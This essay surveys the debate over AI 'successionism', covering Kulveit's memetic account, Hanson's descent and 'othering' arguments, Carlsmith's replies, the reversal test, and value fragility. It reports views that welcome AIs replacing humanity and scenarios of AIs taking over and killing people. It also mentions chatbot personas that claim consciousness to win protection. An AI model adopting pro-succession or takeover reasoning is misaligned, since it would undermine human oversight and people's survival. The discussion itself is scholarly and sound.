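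Headlines have overstated the evidence. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes an essay by David A. Price about people in technology whom Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". But by Landymore's account, some of these people are only "pretty okay with" humanity's replacement, which is much weaker than hoping for it. Shapiro thinks the number of people who see humanity as a stepping stone is growing but still small, and Faggella's welcome to Carson suggests that Faggella agrees.

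At least one researcher at a major AI company has said that human extinction would be acceptable, and employees of several companies find the subject interesting enough to spend a day on it. The share of them who agree is unknown. A survey would also have to distinguish people who welcome succession from those who only expect it. Teslo quotes an employee of a big AI lab who, like Sutton, sees no alternative to a future in which AI rules people, but who takes no pride in it. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, though he thought it much better than everyone dying.

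### Kulveit's explanation

Kulveit tries to explain why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. He starts from the idea that beliefs can catch on because they relieve mental tension. The brain constantly makes predictions, and when two of its models of the world conflict, people feel cognitive dissonance, a discomfort they want to escape. An engineer who believes both "I am a good person" and "my work might get everyone killed" has this kind of conflict.

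Kulveit finds four other sources of tension in AI. People feel sad at the thought of human achievements becoming irrelevant, and they dread extinction. They want to be on the winning side of history, which seems to be AI's. Several centuries of experience have also taught them that technology usually makes life better, which conflicts with warnings that AI might end it. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development and to grow as machines approach human-level intelligence.

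Next, people combine ideas already in circulation, and the combinations that relieve the tension spread. Kulveit thinks the most successful ones will tell people working on AI that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Some existing ideas lower people's opinion of humanity, for example by dwelling on its cruelty. Others raise their opinion of AI, by comparing the defense of humans to racism or by calling AIs our children. People can also decide that succession is inevitable, so nobody is to blame for it. Kulveit adds that chatbots may spread milder versions of these ideas, since a persona that claims to be conscious and talks about partnership with humans can win people's attention and protection.

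Not all his examples fit. He quotes Andreessen's manifesto as an echo of the fascist taste for power, but in the quoted passage Andreessen says that people will always be the masters of technology, which is the opposite of what successionists believe.

### Testing the explanation

Kulveit offers no measurements, but his account predicts that successionism is more common among people who build AI than among engineers in other fields, and that it will become more common as AI improves. It also predicts that people feel distressed about AI before they adopt the view and feel better afterward, and that some of them lose interest in the view if they move to another field.

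Even if the first prediction came true, it would only weakly support Kulveit's explanation, because people who find machine minds inspiring are more likely to go into AI. A better test would survey students before they chose a career and again every year or two. The explanation would gain support if those who became successionists had been unusually troubled by AI risk beforehand, but not if they had been excited about robots since childhood.

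Moravec looks like the second kind. He built a toy robot from scrap metal at 10, and in high school he argued that a person whose neurons were replaced one by one might never stop being human. In 1979 his best robot took five hours to travel 90 feet, so he can't have felt much pressure from approaching superintelligence. But he is only one person, and Kulveit mostly explains why an idea spreads, which may have little to do with why its inventor thought of it.

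Some of the post's readers raised similar doubts. One suspected that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness, because they assume that progress is good and don't think seriously about what might go wrong. Another pointed out that being a hero is something people want, not something they predict. This reader thought that some but not all of Kulveit's analysis would still hold if he wrote only about wishful thinking and left out how ideas spread.

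Another difficulty is that people can relieve tension over AI in many ways. Kulveit acknowledges that they can tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. He calls successionism a "less common but unsurprising" result. But if almost any comforting belief would have been unsurprising, the fact that some people hold this one is weak evidence for the theory.

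### Turning it on the opponents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write much the same post about AI safety, whose supporters also get to be heroes by saving the human race. Another reader wondered whether expecting disaster might be comfortable too, because further bad news no longer hurts much and nobody can blame you for failing to prevent something nearly certain. Opponents of succession may also want to protect their sense of being special, a motive psychologists have looked for in people's reactions to robots.

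Ngo thought that Kulveit should have answered the successionists' arguments before explaining their psychology. Another participant in the discussion of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* described Ngo's point as a warning about escalating "memetic warfare" between the AI safety movement and its opponents. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about pessimism and notes for a post about it, and he accepted that more varied examples would have helped. He also said that explaining why an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If so, the fact that his explanation makes successionism less attractive is not evidence that successionism is wrong, because a similar explanation would do the same to a true belief.

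Successionists can therefore reply that Kulveit hasn't refuted them. One reader who liked his post said it left open the main question of whether humans are the best long-term guardians of value or an advanced AI might be better. Kulveit would partly agree, since he says at the outset that he is setting aside whether successionist claims are true. He does think they are false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons separately. One is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery. Another is that a wiser humanity might one day choose succession, but people now are in no position to decide for everyone who comes after them.

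A reader who doesn't work in AI, and so lacks the engineer's motive, argued that if there are many ways to destroy civilization, humans will find one before long, with or without AI. A powerful AI might not protect people, but it could probably protect itself, so building one may be the best way to make sure that some intelligence survives in the solar system. Whatever the reader's reasons for wanting to believe this, anyone rebutting it would have to show that humanity's chances without AI are better than the argument assumes, or that a universe containing only the AI would be worth no more than an empty one.

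Shiller's premises are also true or false regardless of what drew him to them. Kulveit's explanation is more of a threat to Sutton's pride in the machines, because Sutton himself describes that pride as a choice about how to feel. When someone chooses the happier of two descriptions of the same events, it is fair to ask whether they chose it for that reason.

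## The case that the discomfort comes from a narrow self-image

Kulveit suspects that people welcome AI successors because the idea comforts them. Robin Hanson instead faults the people who recoil from AI successors. He thinks they identify with too small a part of what they come from, and so mistake their own heirs for invaders. He has several independent arguments for this.

### Strange descendants, with or without AI

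Hanson's main argument comes from the 2023 blog post in which he described how detailed futures upset people. It goes roughly like this:

1. Human culture is very plastic, so people can grow up with almost any values.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy.
3. Technological and economic change will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.
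4. So even purely human descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours.
5. If this happens soon enough, people alive now will share the world with those descendants, who will be more powerful and may come into conflict with them.

AI researchers call a system "aligned" when it pursues the goals people intend it to have. Hanson concludes that the future was never going to be aligned in that sense, and that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future.

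A fiftyfold speed-up would pack a century of change into two years. A woman who was 40 when it began would live through a thousand years of change by the time she turned 60. She might fit into her world no better than an 11th-century peasant would fit into ours.

Anthropologists have plenty of evidence for the first premise. The second is more approximate, since technology can advance quickly while home life stays much the same, as McCarthy pointed out. People also learn many of their values in childhood, which lasts as long as it ever did.

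The third premise has a more awkward problem, because it is unclear what would make the economy change fifty times faster without artificial minds. Hanson's own em economy grows so quickly because employers can copy workers, whereas ordinary people take about twenty years to raise. If the speed-up depends on AI or ems, then artificial minds largely cause the strangeness of our near descendants, and Hanson can't use that strangeness to show that AI makes little difference.

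He could retreat to the weaker claim that humans will become just as strange without AI, but more slowly. His *AI is Acceleration* comes close to this, arguing that most of the issues people have with AI are issues with the future, which AI might bring sooner. People have been moving away from the environments they evolved in for thousands of years. Descendants have always ended up stronger than their living ancestors and have adopted different values despite their ancestors' objections, yet the ancestors usually made great sacrifices for them.

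This version is more plausible but less troubling for Hanson's opponents. A change that takes 3,000 years gives each generation time to notice where it is heading and resist, whereas one that takes 60 years may give most people no chance to influence it.

Hanson concedes some differences between ordinary cultural change and the takeover that many people fear, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. The AI would come from "metal and math" instead of bodies, sex and parenting, though he doubts that this matters much. The change would also be far faster, though he finds that speed implausible. And because a single AI would take over, instead of a whole society changing, obsolete humans would be less likely to keep their property. He says that even among humans, nobody can be sure that the old would get to retire in peace if a thousand years of cultural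 change happened in a decade.

One reader replied that Hanson had not highlighted that all humans die in one of these scenarios. That difference matters more than the ones he listed, because someone whose great-grandchildren hold incomprehensible beliefs has lost much less than someone whose great-grandchildren are dead. Hanson did ask his critics how sure they were that radically changed humans wouldn't kill older generations too. The question is fair, but the answer depends on how likely humans and AIs each are to kill people, and those odds could differ even if both will have unfamiliar values.

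### Does the argument against AI prove too much?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it is hard to predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. Evolution favored humans who found calories and had children, but nobody could easily have predicted from this that humans would enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and sex with contraception. A powerful AI's wants would be just as hard to predict, and most of them would be easier to satisfy without people. Yudkowsky and Soares also think joy is rare among possible minds, so the AI probably wouldn't have a happy life after we were gone.

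Hanson replied in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published the day the book came out, that this argument proves too much. Culture and natural selection will change human descendants too. If nobody can predict what a mind shaped by such a process will want, and joy is rare, then our human descendants should also become joyless killers. Some people told him that AI differs because it changes faster. He answered that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the creatures involved live through.

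One of the book's authors responded in the comments with a comparison to car engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, and random changes to an engine will break it, but a skilled engineer can change its design without breaking it. Likewise, beings who value fun can deliberately create others who do, but they shouldn't expect it to happen by chance. Hanson asked whether skilled changes of this kind would really be easier to make in humans than in AIs.

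One reader noted that selection starting from humans will probably modify humans rather than produce something alien. A baby already has a brain that can feel joy, and its parents don't need to know how that brain works. Designers who wanted an AI to feel joy might have to understand joy first, unless Hanson is right that joy is common among minds. So someone can consistently worry more about AI than about the next few generations of humans, even though this doesn't guarantee that human descendants will stay joyful for 10,000 years.

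### The charge of "othering"

Hanson calls the extra fear of AI "othering", which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. In his April 2023 essay, he says most people now disapprove of treating other humans, and even animals, this way, but that othering AIs is becoming respectable. He recommends trade instead, arguing that in recent centuries people have usually done better by exchanging goods and ideas with their enemies than by trying to isolate or destroy them.

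Hanson expects AIs to make good trading partners because companies will design them for jobs that humans used to do, which will require them to think and act roughly as humans do. His argument doesn't depend on AIs being kind. Working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their savings, but according to Hanson, economists don't think altruism is the main thing that prevents this. People fear punishment and disapproval, and they know that if one group is killed for its savings, they might be the next victims. He thinks AIs would have the same reasons not to kill humans and take their property.

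In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the charge, which he reconstructs as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder and steal, and to pursue values that would leave the future worthless. According to the charge, both beliefs are false, so the extra fear is arbitrary favoritism toward one's own group.

Carlsmith rejects the suggestion that people like Yudkowsky are prejudiced against silicon, since they generally care about the happiness of digital minds. (Judging by surveys of substratism, the prejudice may be more common among the public.) He also denies that it is always wrong to fear those who are different. A man who likes to murder people is different from most people, and parents are right to keep their babies away from him. Ethics has to draw lines somewhere, or nobody could explain why people may own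 laptops but not slaves.

The argument then depends on whether AIs would be more dangerous than future humans. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy would have humanlike values. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws would protect people even if AIs held most of the military power. A reader of Hanson's essay doubted that methods for dealing with deceptive humans would work on a superintelligent system.

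The example of the retirees supports these doubts. Retirees can vote, many have children who love them, and nearly everyone who might rob them expects to grow old, whereas no AI expects to become human.

Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about what AIs would be like. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that even unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and share human moral concepts. He therefore sees no good reason, from an impartial point of view, to privilege "human values" over "AI values". He would give AIs some control of the future, just as he would give some to children who disagreed with him. But if his forecast is wrong and the AIs feel nothing, even someone with no bias toward humans could object to handing them the future.

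Another kind of othering treats all AIs as a single bloc. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't see themselves as a group. AIs might be just as divided. A second reader replied that the outcome for humans could be much the same unless many of the AIs were reliably on the humans' side. History gives the second reader some support, since the European empires fought one another for centuries while taking other people's land.

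### Would the ancient Greeks have been right to stop us?

Carlsmith takes Hanson's claim about future humans more seriously. He suspects Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they had time to think about them. But he asks what would follow if our human descendants really would drift until their world was worthless by our standards. Anyone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to exert more control over it, including over the values of people not yet born.

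Hanson discourages such control by asking whether we aren't glad that the Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong question. Almost everyone is glad that the process that created them didn't produce someone with different values instead. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered.

He suggests asking whether the Greeks would be glad, after careful reflection, that they hadn't controlled us. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If we could explain to him why it was wrong and he came to agree, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

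Hanson can't give this answer, because he thinks competition, chance and economic change have altered people's values more than reasoning has. On his view, the Greeks might reject our values even after hearing all our arguments. But then it is unclear why we should imitate their lack of control, since doing so would give us descendants whose values we would reject on reflection.

Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control what later people value. In his next essay he calls parts of Hanson's critique implausible but says that Hanson is "pointing at a real discomfort". He distinguishes control over who comes to exist from brainwashing. If a rolling boulder is about to press a button that creates Sally, and you divert it to a button that creates Bill, you haven't changed Sally's mind. But a government that did this for every future citizen would still have enormous power over them.

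### The argument from descent

Hanson thinks natural selection favors creatures that are wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent toward their own descendants, however strange. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an August 2023 Quillette essay whose title borrows Moravec's phrase, he says that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and that an instinct to fight them would therefore be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

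Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them shape their own and their descendants' behavior. For most of the history of life, these were in DNA, but he thinks that for at least the last 10,000 years most human "genes" have been in culture. People are now giving AIs tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and he expects AIs to pass these tendencies on when they build better AIs.

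In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means the word "descendants" literally. In the general theory of natural selection, he says, a thing's descendants are whatever it causes to resemble it in the future. Even a kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles in the same direction has descendants, though they share almost nothing with it and soon stop. A novel that leads others to write similar novels does better. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit many of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

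Even if Hanson is right about what natural selection favors, it doesn't follow that people should want it. He can say that an instinct to fight AIs fails to spread our traits, but most people who object to being replaced have some other aim. Couples who use contraception are also making an evolutionary mistake, but most of them have no reason to regret it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a paper on human enhancement, observes that evolution "doesn't care about human happiness" and may have favored cruelty and rape.

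His claim about natural selection is also doubtful. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, says he confuses genes with memes (pieces of culture that people copy). A human body carries several lines of inheritance, including its DNA, its culture and its gut bacteria, and what helps one may harm another. Another post on the same blog argues, for example, that memes have lowered birth rates in rich countries by diverting time and money from raising children. AIs may inherit our memes, but they won't inherit our DNA unless someone works hard to preserve it. People who object to AI successors are therefore defending their genetic line against competition from a cultural one, which is no mistake if the goal is to pass on DNA.

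A commenter on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* added that biology and tradition have given people a desire for human descendants, not for AI ones. Calling both "descendants" doesn't transfer the desire to AIs. A father may be proud that his students continue his research, but nobody would expect this to console him for the death of his daughter.

Hanson uses an analogy to answer the objection that AIs might harm our human descendants. Suppose someone wanted to keep everyone on Earth because people living in space might outnumber and kill those who stayed behind. He thinks this would be a mistake because there are no space people yet, and both groups would be our descendants. But a parent on Earth could reasonably ask whether the settlers would attack her grandchildren. Children alive today will live alongside advanced AIs, so for them the AIs could be the kind of coexisting rivals that Hanson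 says creatures evolved to be wary of. AIs that killed those children would also fail his test of doing little harm to other descendants.

### Which origins a person identifies with

People can trace their origins to more than their DNA. In the post *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson notes that most people mix the values of their local culture with their genetic personality. Someone adopted from another country might feel closer to the parents who raised her than to a biological cousin, while her brother might feel the opposite. Other people identify most with having a mind, whatever it runs on, or with life as a whole.

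What people identify with affects which futures they see as survival. A person who identifies with her genes may see a world of AIs as the end of her line. Someone who identifies with her culture may see the same world as a continuation if the AIs still perform Shakespeare and argue about justice. Someone who identifies with life in general might take comfort in a planet of thriving forests with no people or machines on it.

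If people are free to identify with any of their origins, a person who identifies with human bodies and families hasn't made an error. To call her self-image too narrow, Hanson needs a further reason to think a wider one would be better.

Philosophers who study what people fundamentally are might supply a broader self-image. Sauchelli points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that writers who warn that AI threatens "us" rarely say who that includes. Some already include more than our species. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, counts any new kinds of moral agents we create as part of humanity.

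Sauchelli compares two popular theories. Animalism holds that each of us is a human organism. The psychological approach holds that we are minds, which could in principle outlast their original bodies. Many people believe that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would go with it, and this intuition favors the psychological approach. Different versions of each theory have different implications for machines.

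| What we are | Could a machine be one of us? | If only our brains stayed alive |
|---|---|---|
| Human organisms | No | We would be gone |
| Human organisms or their biological successors | No | We would be gone |
| Minds that need living tissue | Only with suitable living tissue | We would survive |
| Minds that could run on other materials | Yes, with the right kind of mental life | We would survive |

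The last column is based on Sauchelli's example of people who save themselves from a ruined environment by replacing everything but their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. Bernal's brains in cylinders are nearly the same case. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction wouldn't count this as extinction, and he says those who wouldn't should prefer some version of the psychological approach. They would then have to consider whether a machine could be one of us.

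In one of Sauchelli's scenarios, an engineered pandemic kills every member of *Homo sapiens*, but conscious AIs, which did not cause it, survive. Someone who accepts the last theory in the table may have reason to think this is better for humanity than a pandemic that leaves nobody. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems could be some of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are.

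The widest theory may include too much. Suppose the pandemic killed everyone on Earth while a civilization of conscious beings with memories, plans and friendships flourished on a distant planet. Few people would say that humanity had survived there. If the theory needs to require some connection with human history to exclude these aliens, then having the right kind of mind isn't enough, and people can reasonably disagree about which connections count.

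Deciding who belongs to "us" also doesn't determine how we should treat everyone else or who should be in charge. Sauchelli says AIs might deserve moral consideration without being part of humanity, as some animals do. And a person can accept someone as one of us but refuse to be ruled by them.

### The reversal test

Hanson often says that people simply fear change. In their paper, Bostrom and Ord offer a way to check whether this explains a particular opinion. They define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

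Researchers offered the same six combinations of reliability and price to two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was used to. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent kept theirs, and only 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one. Most people in both groups seemed to prefer what they already had.

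The reversal test applies when someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence. You ask whether reducing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly higher or lower. That would be a surprising coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord think the person should explain why it is true. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

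If values keep changing at today's pace, the values of people in 2126 will differ from ours by a century's worth of change. With Hanson's fiftyfold speed-up, they would differ by 5,000 years' worth, a longer span than separates us from the builders of the Great Pyramid. Many people would think that was bad.

Now suppose that values changed at only a tenth of today's pace, so that people in 2126 had the moral outlook we might expect in 2036. Many people would dislike this too, because hardly any of our mistakes would be corrected in a hundred years. If values in the American South had changed that slowly after 1826, slavery might have remained acceptable there well into the 20th century. Someone who rejects both futures seems to believe that today's pace happens to be right, although nobody chose it for its results.

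The easiest reply is that how far values move is the wrong thing to measure, because they can move equally far toward kindness or cruelty. A person who welcomes the abolition of slavery and fears a civilization that cares only about growth wants changes she could come to endorse, whatever their size. She would accept a large change of that kind sooner than a small change for the worse.

Another possible reply is that change is itself disruptive. Bostrom and Ord mention that the United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement, even though the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. For raising intelligence, they answer that people would go through the disruption once and benefit forever. That answer works less well for values that keep changing quickly, because the disruption would recur. Parents in every generation would find their grown children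 incomprehensible, and nobody could plan a pension around laws that the next set of voters might find absurd.

The argument from risk is also stronger against changing values than against raising intelligence. Bostrom and Ord think uncertainty favors the status quo only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Smarter people might prevent pandemics and other disasters, so raising intelligence could lower the overall risk. Stranger values would not by themselves give people this advantage. People with such values might be wiser than we are, but if they were monstrous and held all the power, nobody could undo the change.

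Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large. It would be odd if the best possible pace of moral change were exactly today's, but it would not be odd if it were somewhere between a tenth of today's pace and fifty times today's pace. The test is therefore a stronger challenge to someone who objects to slightly faster moral change than to someone who objects to the future Hanson predicts.

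People can also pass the test by accepting that a change in the opposite direction would be good. Bostrom and Ord say this of the philosopher Michael Sandel. He opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents more control over their children, and he seems to think parents already have too much. Similarly, a traditionalist who wishes values had changed less over the past century isn't biased toward the status quo, though that opinion may be wrong for other reasons.

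Other philosophers have questioned the test more generally. Clarke's (2016) *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its challenge. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* argues that favoring the status quo can be fully rational, because it may be reasonable to prefer valuable things that already exist.

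### Reversing twice

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to take account of transition costs, risk and similar worries. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people are about to become smarter than they ever were. Hardly anyone would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this. But if it is good to end up smarter in this way, raising intelligence would probably have been good even without the poison.

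We can try the same test on values. Suppose birth rates fall so low that most voters are over 70 and moral opinion almost stops changing. To restore the usual pace, schools give every child an AI tutor that encourages them to question their parents' beliefs. Decades later, birth rates recover. If the tutors stay, values will change much faster than they did before birth rates fell.

Many people would want to remove the tutors at that point, or at least tone them down, and they wouldn't seem as foolish as people who poisoned their own water, because the tutors were there to correct an imbalance that no longer exists. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about height. If a natural factor were making people shorter, it might make sense to give them growth hormone and to stop once the factor went away, because nobody gains much if everyone is four inches taller. The speed of moral change seems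 more like height than intelligence, since more of it isn't obviously better.

### What these arguments can and can't debunk

Suppose a man says he would hate machines to inherit the world because their values would be strange. You could ask him to imagine human descendants with the same values, who would treat him and his family just as the machines would. If he no longer minds, strangeness wasn't his real reason. He may be prejudiced against machine minds, as Hanson suspects, or he may care more about his own kind, as a mother cares more about her own son. Hanson's comparison with future humans can't show which explanation is right, or whether caring more about one's own kind is a mistake.

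If the man still minds, Hanson has shown only that the man's worry extends beyond AI. The man could then worry less about machines or more about where human culture is going. Hanson admits that it might be worth considering a proposal to stop change or to set up central powers that could control it worldwide. He fears that this would halt progress, but that is a separate argument about whether the change is worth having.

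None of these arguments can refute a forecast that AIs will kill people. A parent who expects that isn't confused about who her descendants are. To reassure her, Hanson would need evidence about how powerful AIs will behave.

They also have little force against people who mind a change in their role. Hanson calls finding meaning without work "a nice problem to have" and notes that wealthy elites have often found it in sports, art and intellectual pastimes. He may be right, but a wider sense of "we" wouldn't solve the problem. Someone could think of AIs as her children, be proud of everything they did, and still dread having nothing useful to do herself, as many parents do when they get old.

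## The case that something of value would be lost

Even people who accept AIs as family may believe that a world without humans would be worse. Similarly, a couple whose son has done well abroad may still see him as family and yet grieve that nobody will speak the family's language after they die.

People who say that something would be lost may mean that the successors' world would contain less that is good, that what exists now deserves to survive even if something better could replace it, or that humans owe a loyalty to their own kind that doesn't depend on how good anyone is. Proof that machines could be conscious, kind and creative would largely address the first concern, but it would not persuade someone who objects out of loyalty to humans.

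### A future with one thing missing

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that the future could easily turn out almost worthless. He thinks human values have many separate parts, and that losing a single one could sometimes ruin everything.

One part of human value is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except this one. It finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. He also imagines a mind that doesn't value experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

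In Yudkowsky's examples, the value of a future behaves more like a product of its ingredients than a sum, so a mind that left one out would achieve none of that value. If value were a sum of ten equal ingredients, the same mind would still achieve 90 percent of it.

Judging the whole future by human tastes may be less provincial than it seems. Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and whose life stories he could never understand. He says the future looks like that if things go right, but he doesn't expect it to happen by itself. Some humans value strangeness, but a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to create such a galaxy.

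Critics reply that boredom is useful. Any system that does science or builds spacecraft has to try new things, so perhaps every capable mind would have something like boredom. Yudkowsky answers that most such systems would explore only as much as it helped them reach their goals. Suppose a man will spend 10,000 nights in a city and wants only the best possible dinners. He might try a few hundred restaurants and then eat at the best one every night after that. Most people would be sick of it within a month, but it's possible to want good dinners without getting bored of the same restaurant.

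Yudkowsky is probably right that AIs wouldn't necessarily love novelty as humans do just because seeking it is useful. But his bleakest examples assume that one mind shapes the whole future and pursues its goals without limit. If many AIs with different goals had to keep adapting to one another, the world would probably stay more varied, though variety alone wouldn't make it good. Carlsmith has also noted that similar reasoning could apply to small differences in values between humans, so the argument may prove more than its supporters want.

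Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) raises a similar worry about futures without obvious catastrophe. It uses "eutopia" for a future close to the best humanity could achieve, and concludes that reaching one probably isn't easy. People could have abundance, and most of what they want for themselves, and still fall far short. If so, many futures that seem wonderful are worth less than 60 on a scale where extinction is 0 and eutopia is 100. People should then prefer a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of those futures. Forethought concedes that this isn't intuitively obvious.

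Hanson's objection also applies to this argument, which counts against human descendants as well as AIs. To object to AIs in particular, people would have to show that AIs are more likely than human descendants to get something important wrong.

### What a good heir would be like

In a 2018 post, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the AI researcher Paul Christiano responded to people who feel that humanity should be happy for its AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, and that it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. Instead of automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art, he asked optimists to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and maximizing its own strange kind of profit. He said this might have some moral value, but that it certainly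 isn't obvious.

Christiano also distinguished whether an AI deserves kindness from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. A prisoner has a right to decent treatment even if he would make a bad president. Similarly, a machine that could suffer would deserve people's sympathy, but that would not necessarily entitle it to control of their planet.

Christiano thought that a good successor might not need to share human goals exactly. In his thought experiment, researchers simulate the Earth, restarting evolution and letting it run until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours. They test whether its members are "nice", meaning that they would give a simulated civilization of their own a chance to take over rather than risk extinction. If they pass, the researchers show them the real world and give them control of it. Christiano considered a good but unaligned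 successor a plausible Plan B, but he still preferred an AI that tries to do what people want, because it would leave people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that people judge such AIs by a stereotype, a machine whose only goal is making paperclips. The essay cites an informal Twitter poll as evidence that this image helps explain why many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, expect so little from a future run by unaligned AIs. Barnett points out that systems trained on human writing may pick up human moral concepts. That makes the comparison with children more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the comparison with PepsiCo, because a corporation may pursue profit even though everyone who works there understands kindness and fairness.

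An essay in Forethought's newsletter expresses the same fear that amoral, profit-maximizing AIs could take control of most of the world's resources, but also a strong worry that AIs will lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans. It argues that any handover should be to AIs that think hard about ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these differ greatly from current practice. On this view, people could lose a great deal of value by passing on their morals too faithfully. Yudkowsky could partly agree, because he wants the future to inherit both people's morals and their "metamorals", which include the standards by which people improve their morals.

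In an Astral Codex Ten essay about humanity's future, Scott Alexander wrote that he would want a successor to be conscious, among other things, because a future without any consciousness might be a total loss. He thought that, with luck, anything clever enough to outcompete people would be at least as conscious as they are. But he also thought that only a few of the possible ways of processing information might involve consciousness. In humans, it seems closely linked to brain waves, and he saw nothing resembling them in existing AIs.

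He would also find it easier to accept AIs that were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a chatbot can run at once, but working together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He would also want them to care about art, science and philosophy. If people make art largely to impress one another, AIs without human-style individuality might not make any. Music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains developed.

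Some people hope to keep all this by merging with AI. Alexander doubts it would work for long. He points to chess, where for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers working alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens in other fields, people who merge with AI will soon fall behind AIs working alone.

These arguments don't justify rejecting every possible AI successor. Alexander can imagine a good outcome in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly and make beautiful art that we couldn't understand. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* chooses sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that if an alien species had evolved just these, "we might even want to be friends". If AI successors were kind and conscious, liked novelty and cared about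 art, the objection that their world would be empty would not apply, and anyone who still wanted to keep humanity would need another reason.

### Keeping what exists

Humanity's intrinsic value, the value it has for its own sake, might seem to be such a reason. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) argues that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. The paper draws on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who reasons that if nothing valuable exists beyond the Earth, life here contains all the value in the universe. If humans also matter far more than other animals, they have the greatest cosmic significance, and the end of life on Earth might be the end of all value.

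Lavazza and Vilaça want to preserve humanity, but they also use this argument to support building its successors. They say that if the climate or an incurable virus were about to kill everyone, people should try to pass their value on to humanoid robots. These heirs should be at least "sentient (conscious) or rational", so they could be rational but feel nothing. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even unconscious successors could preserve human knowledge for visitors from other planets. That would be little comfort to Yudkowsky, who thinks a universe with nobody to experience it might as well not exist.

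People can believe that humanity is enormously valuable without thinking it irreplaceable. If humans matter because they are conscious and rational, then other conscious and rational beings matter for the same reason. To rule out a replacement, someone would have to hold that it matters who or what has the value, as well as how much value there is.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A person may value an old library as that particular building, and not only for its beauty or usefulness. Or they may value it for their own connection to it, perhaps because they learned to read there. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit themselves.

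Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book of that name, turns Cohen's bias into a simple rule. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* gets for already existing. People should replace it only if:

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Suppose the old library is worth 60 and its extra weight is 15. A new library worth 70 wouldn't justify demolishing it, but one worth 80 would. The city gives up 10 units of value by turning down the library worth 70. Cohen knew this and called conservatism "an expensive taste".

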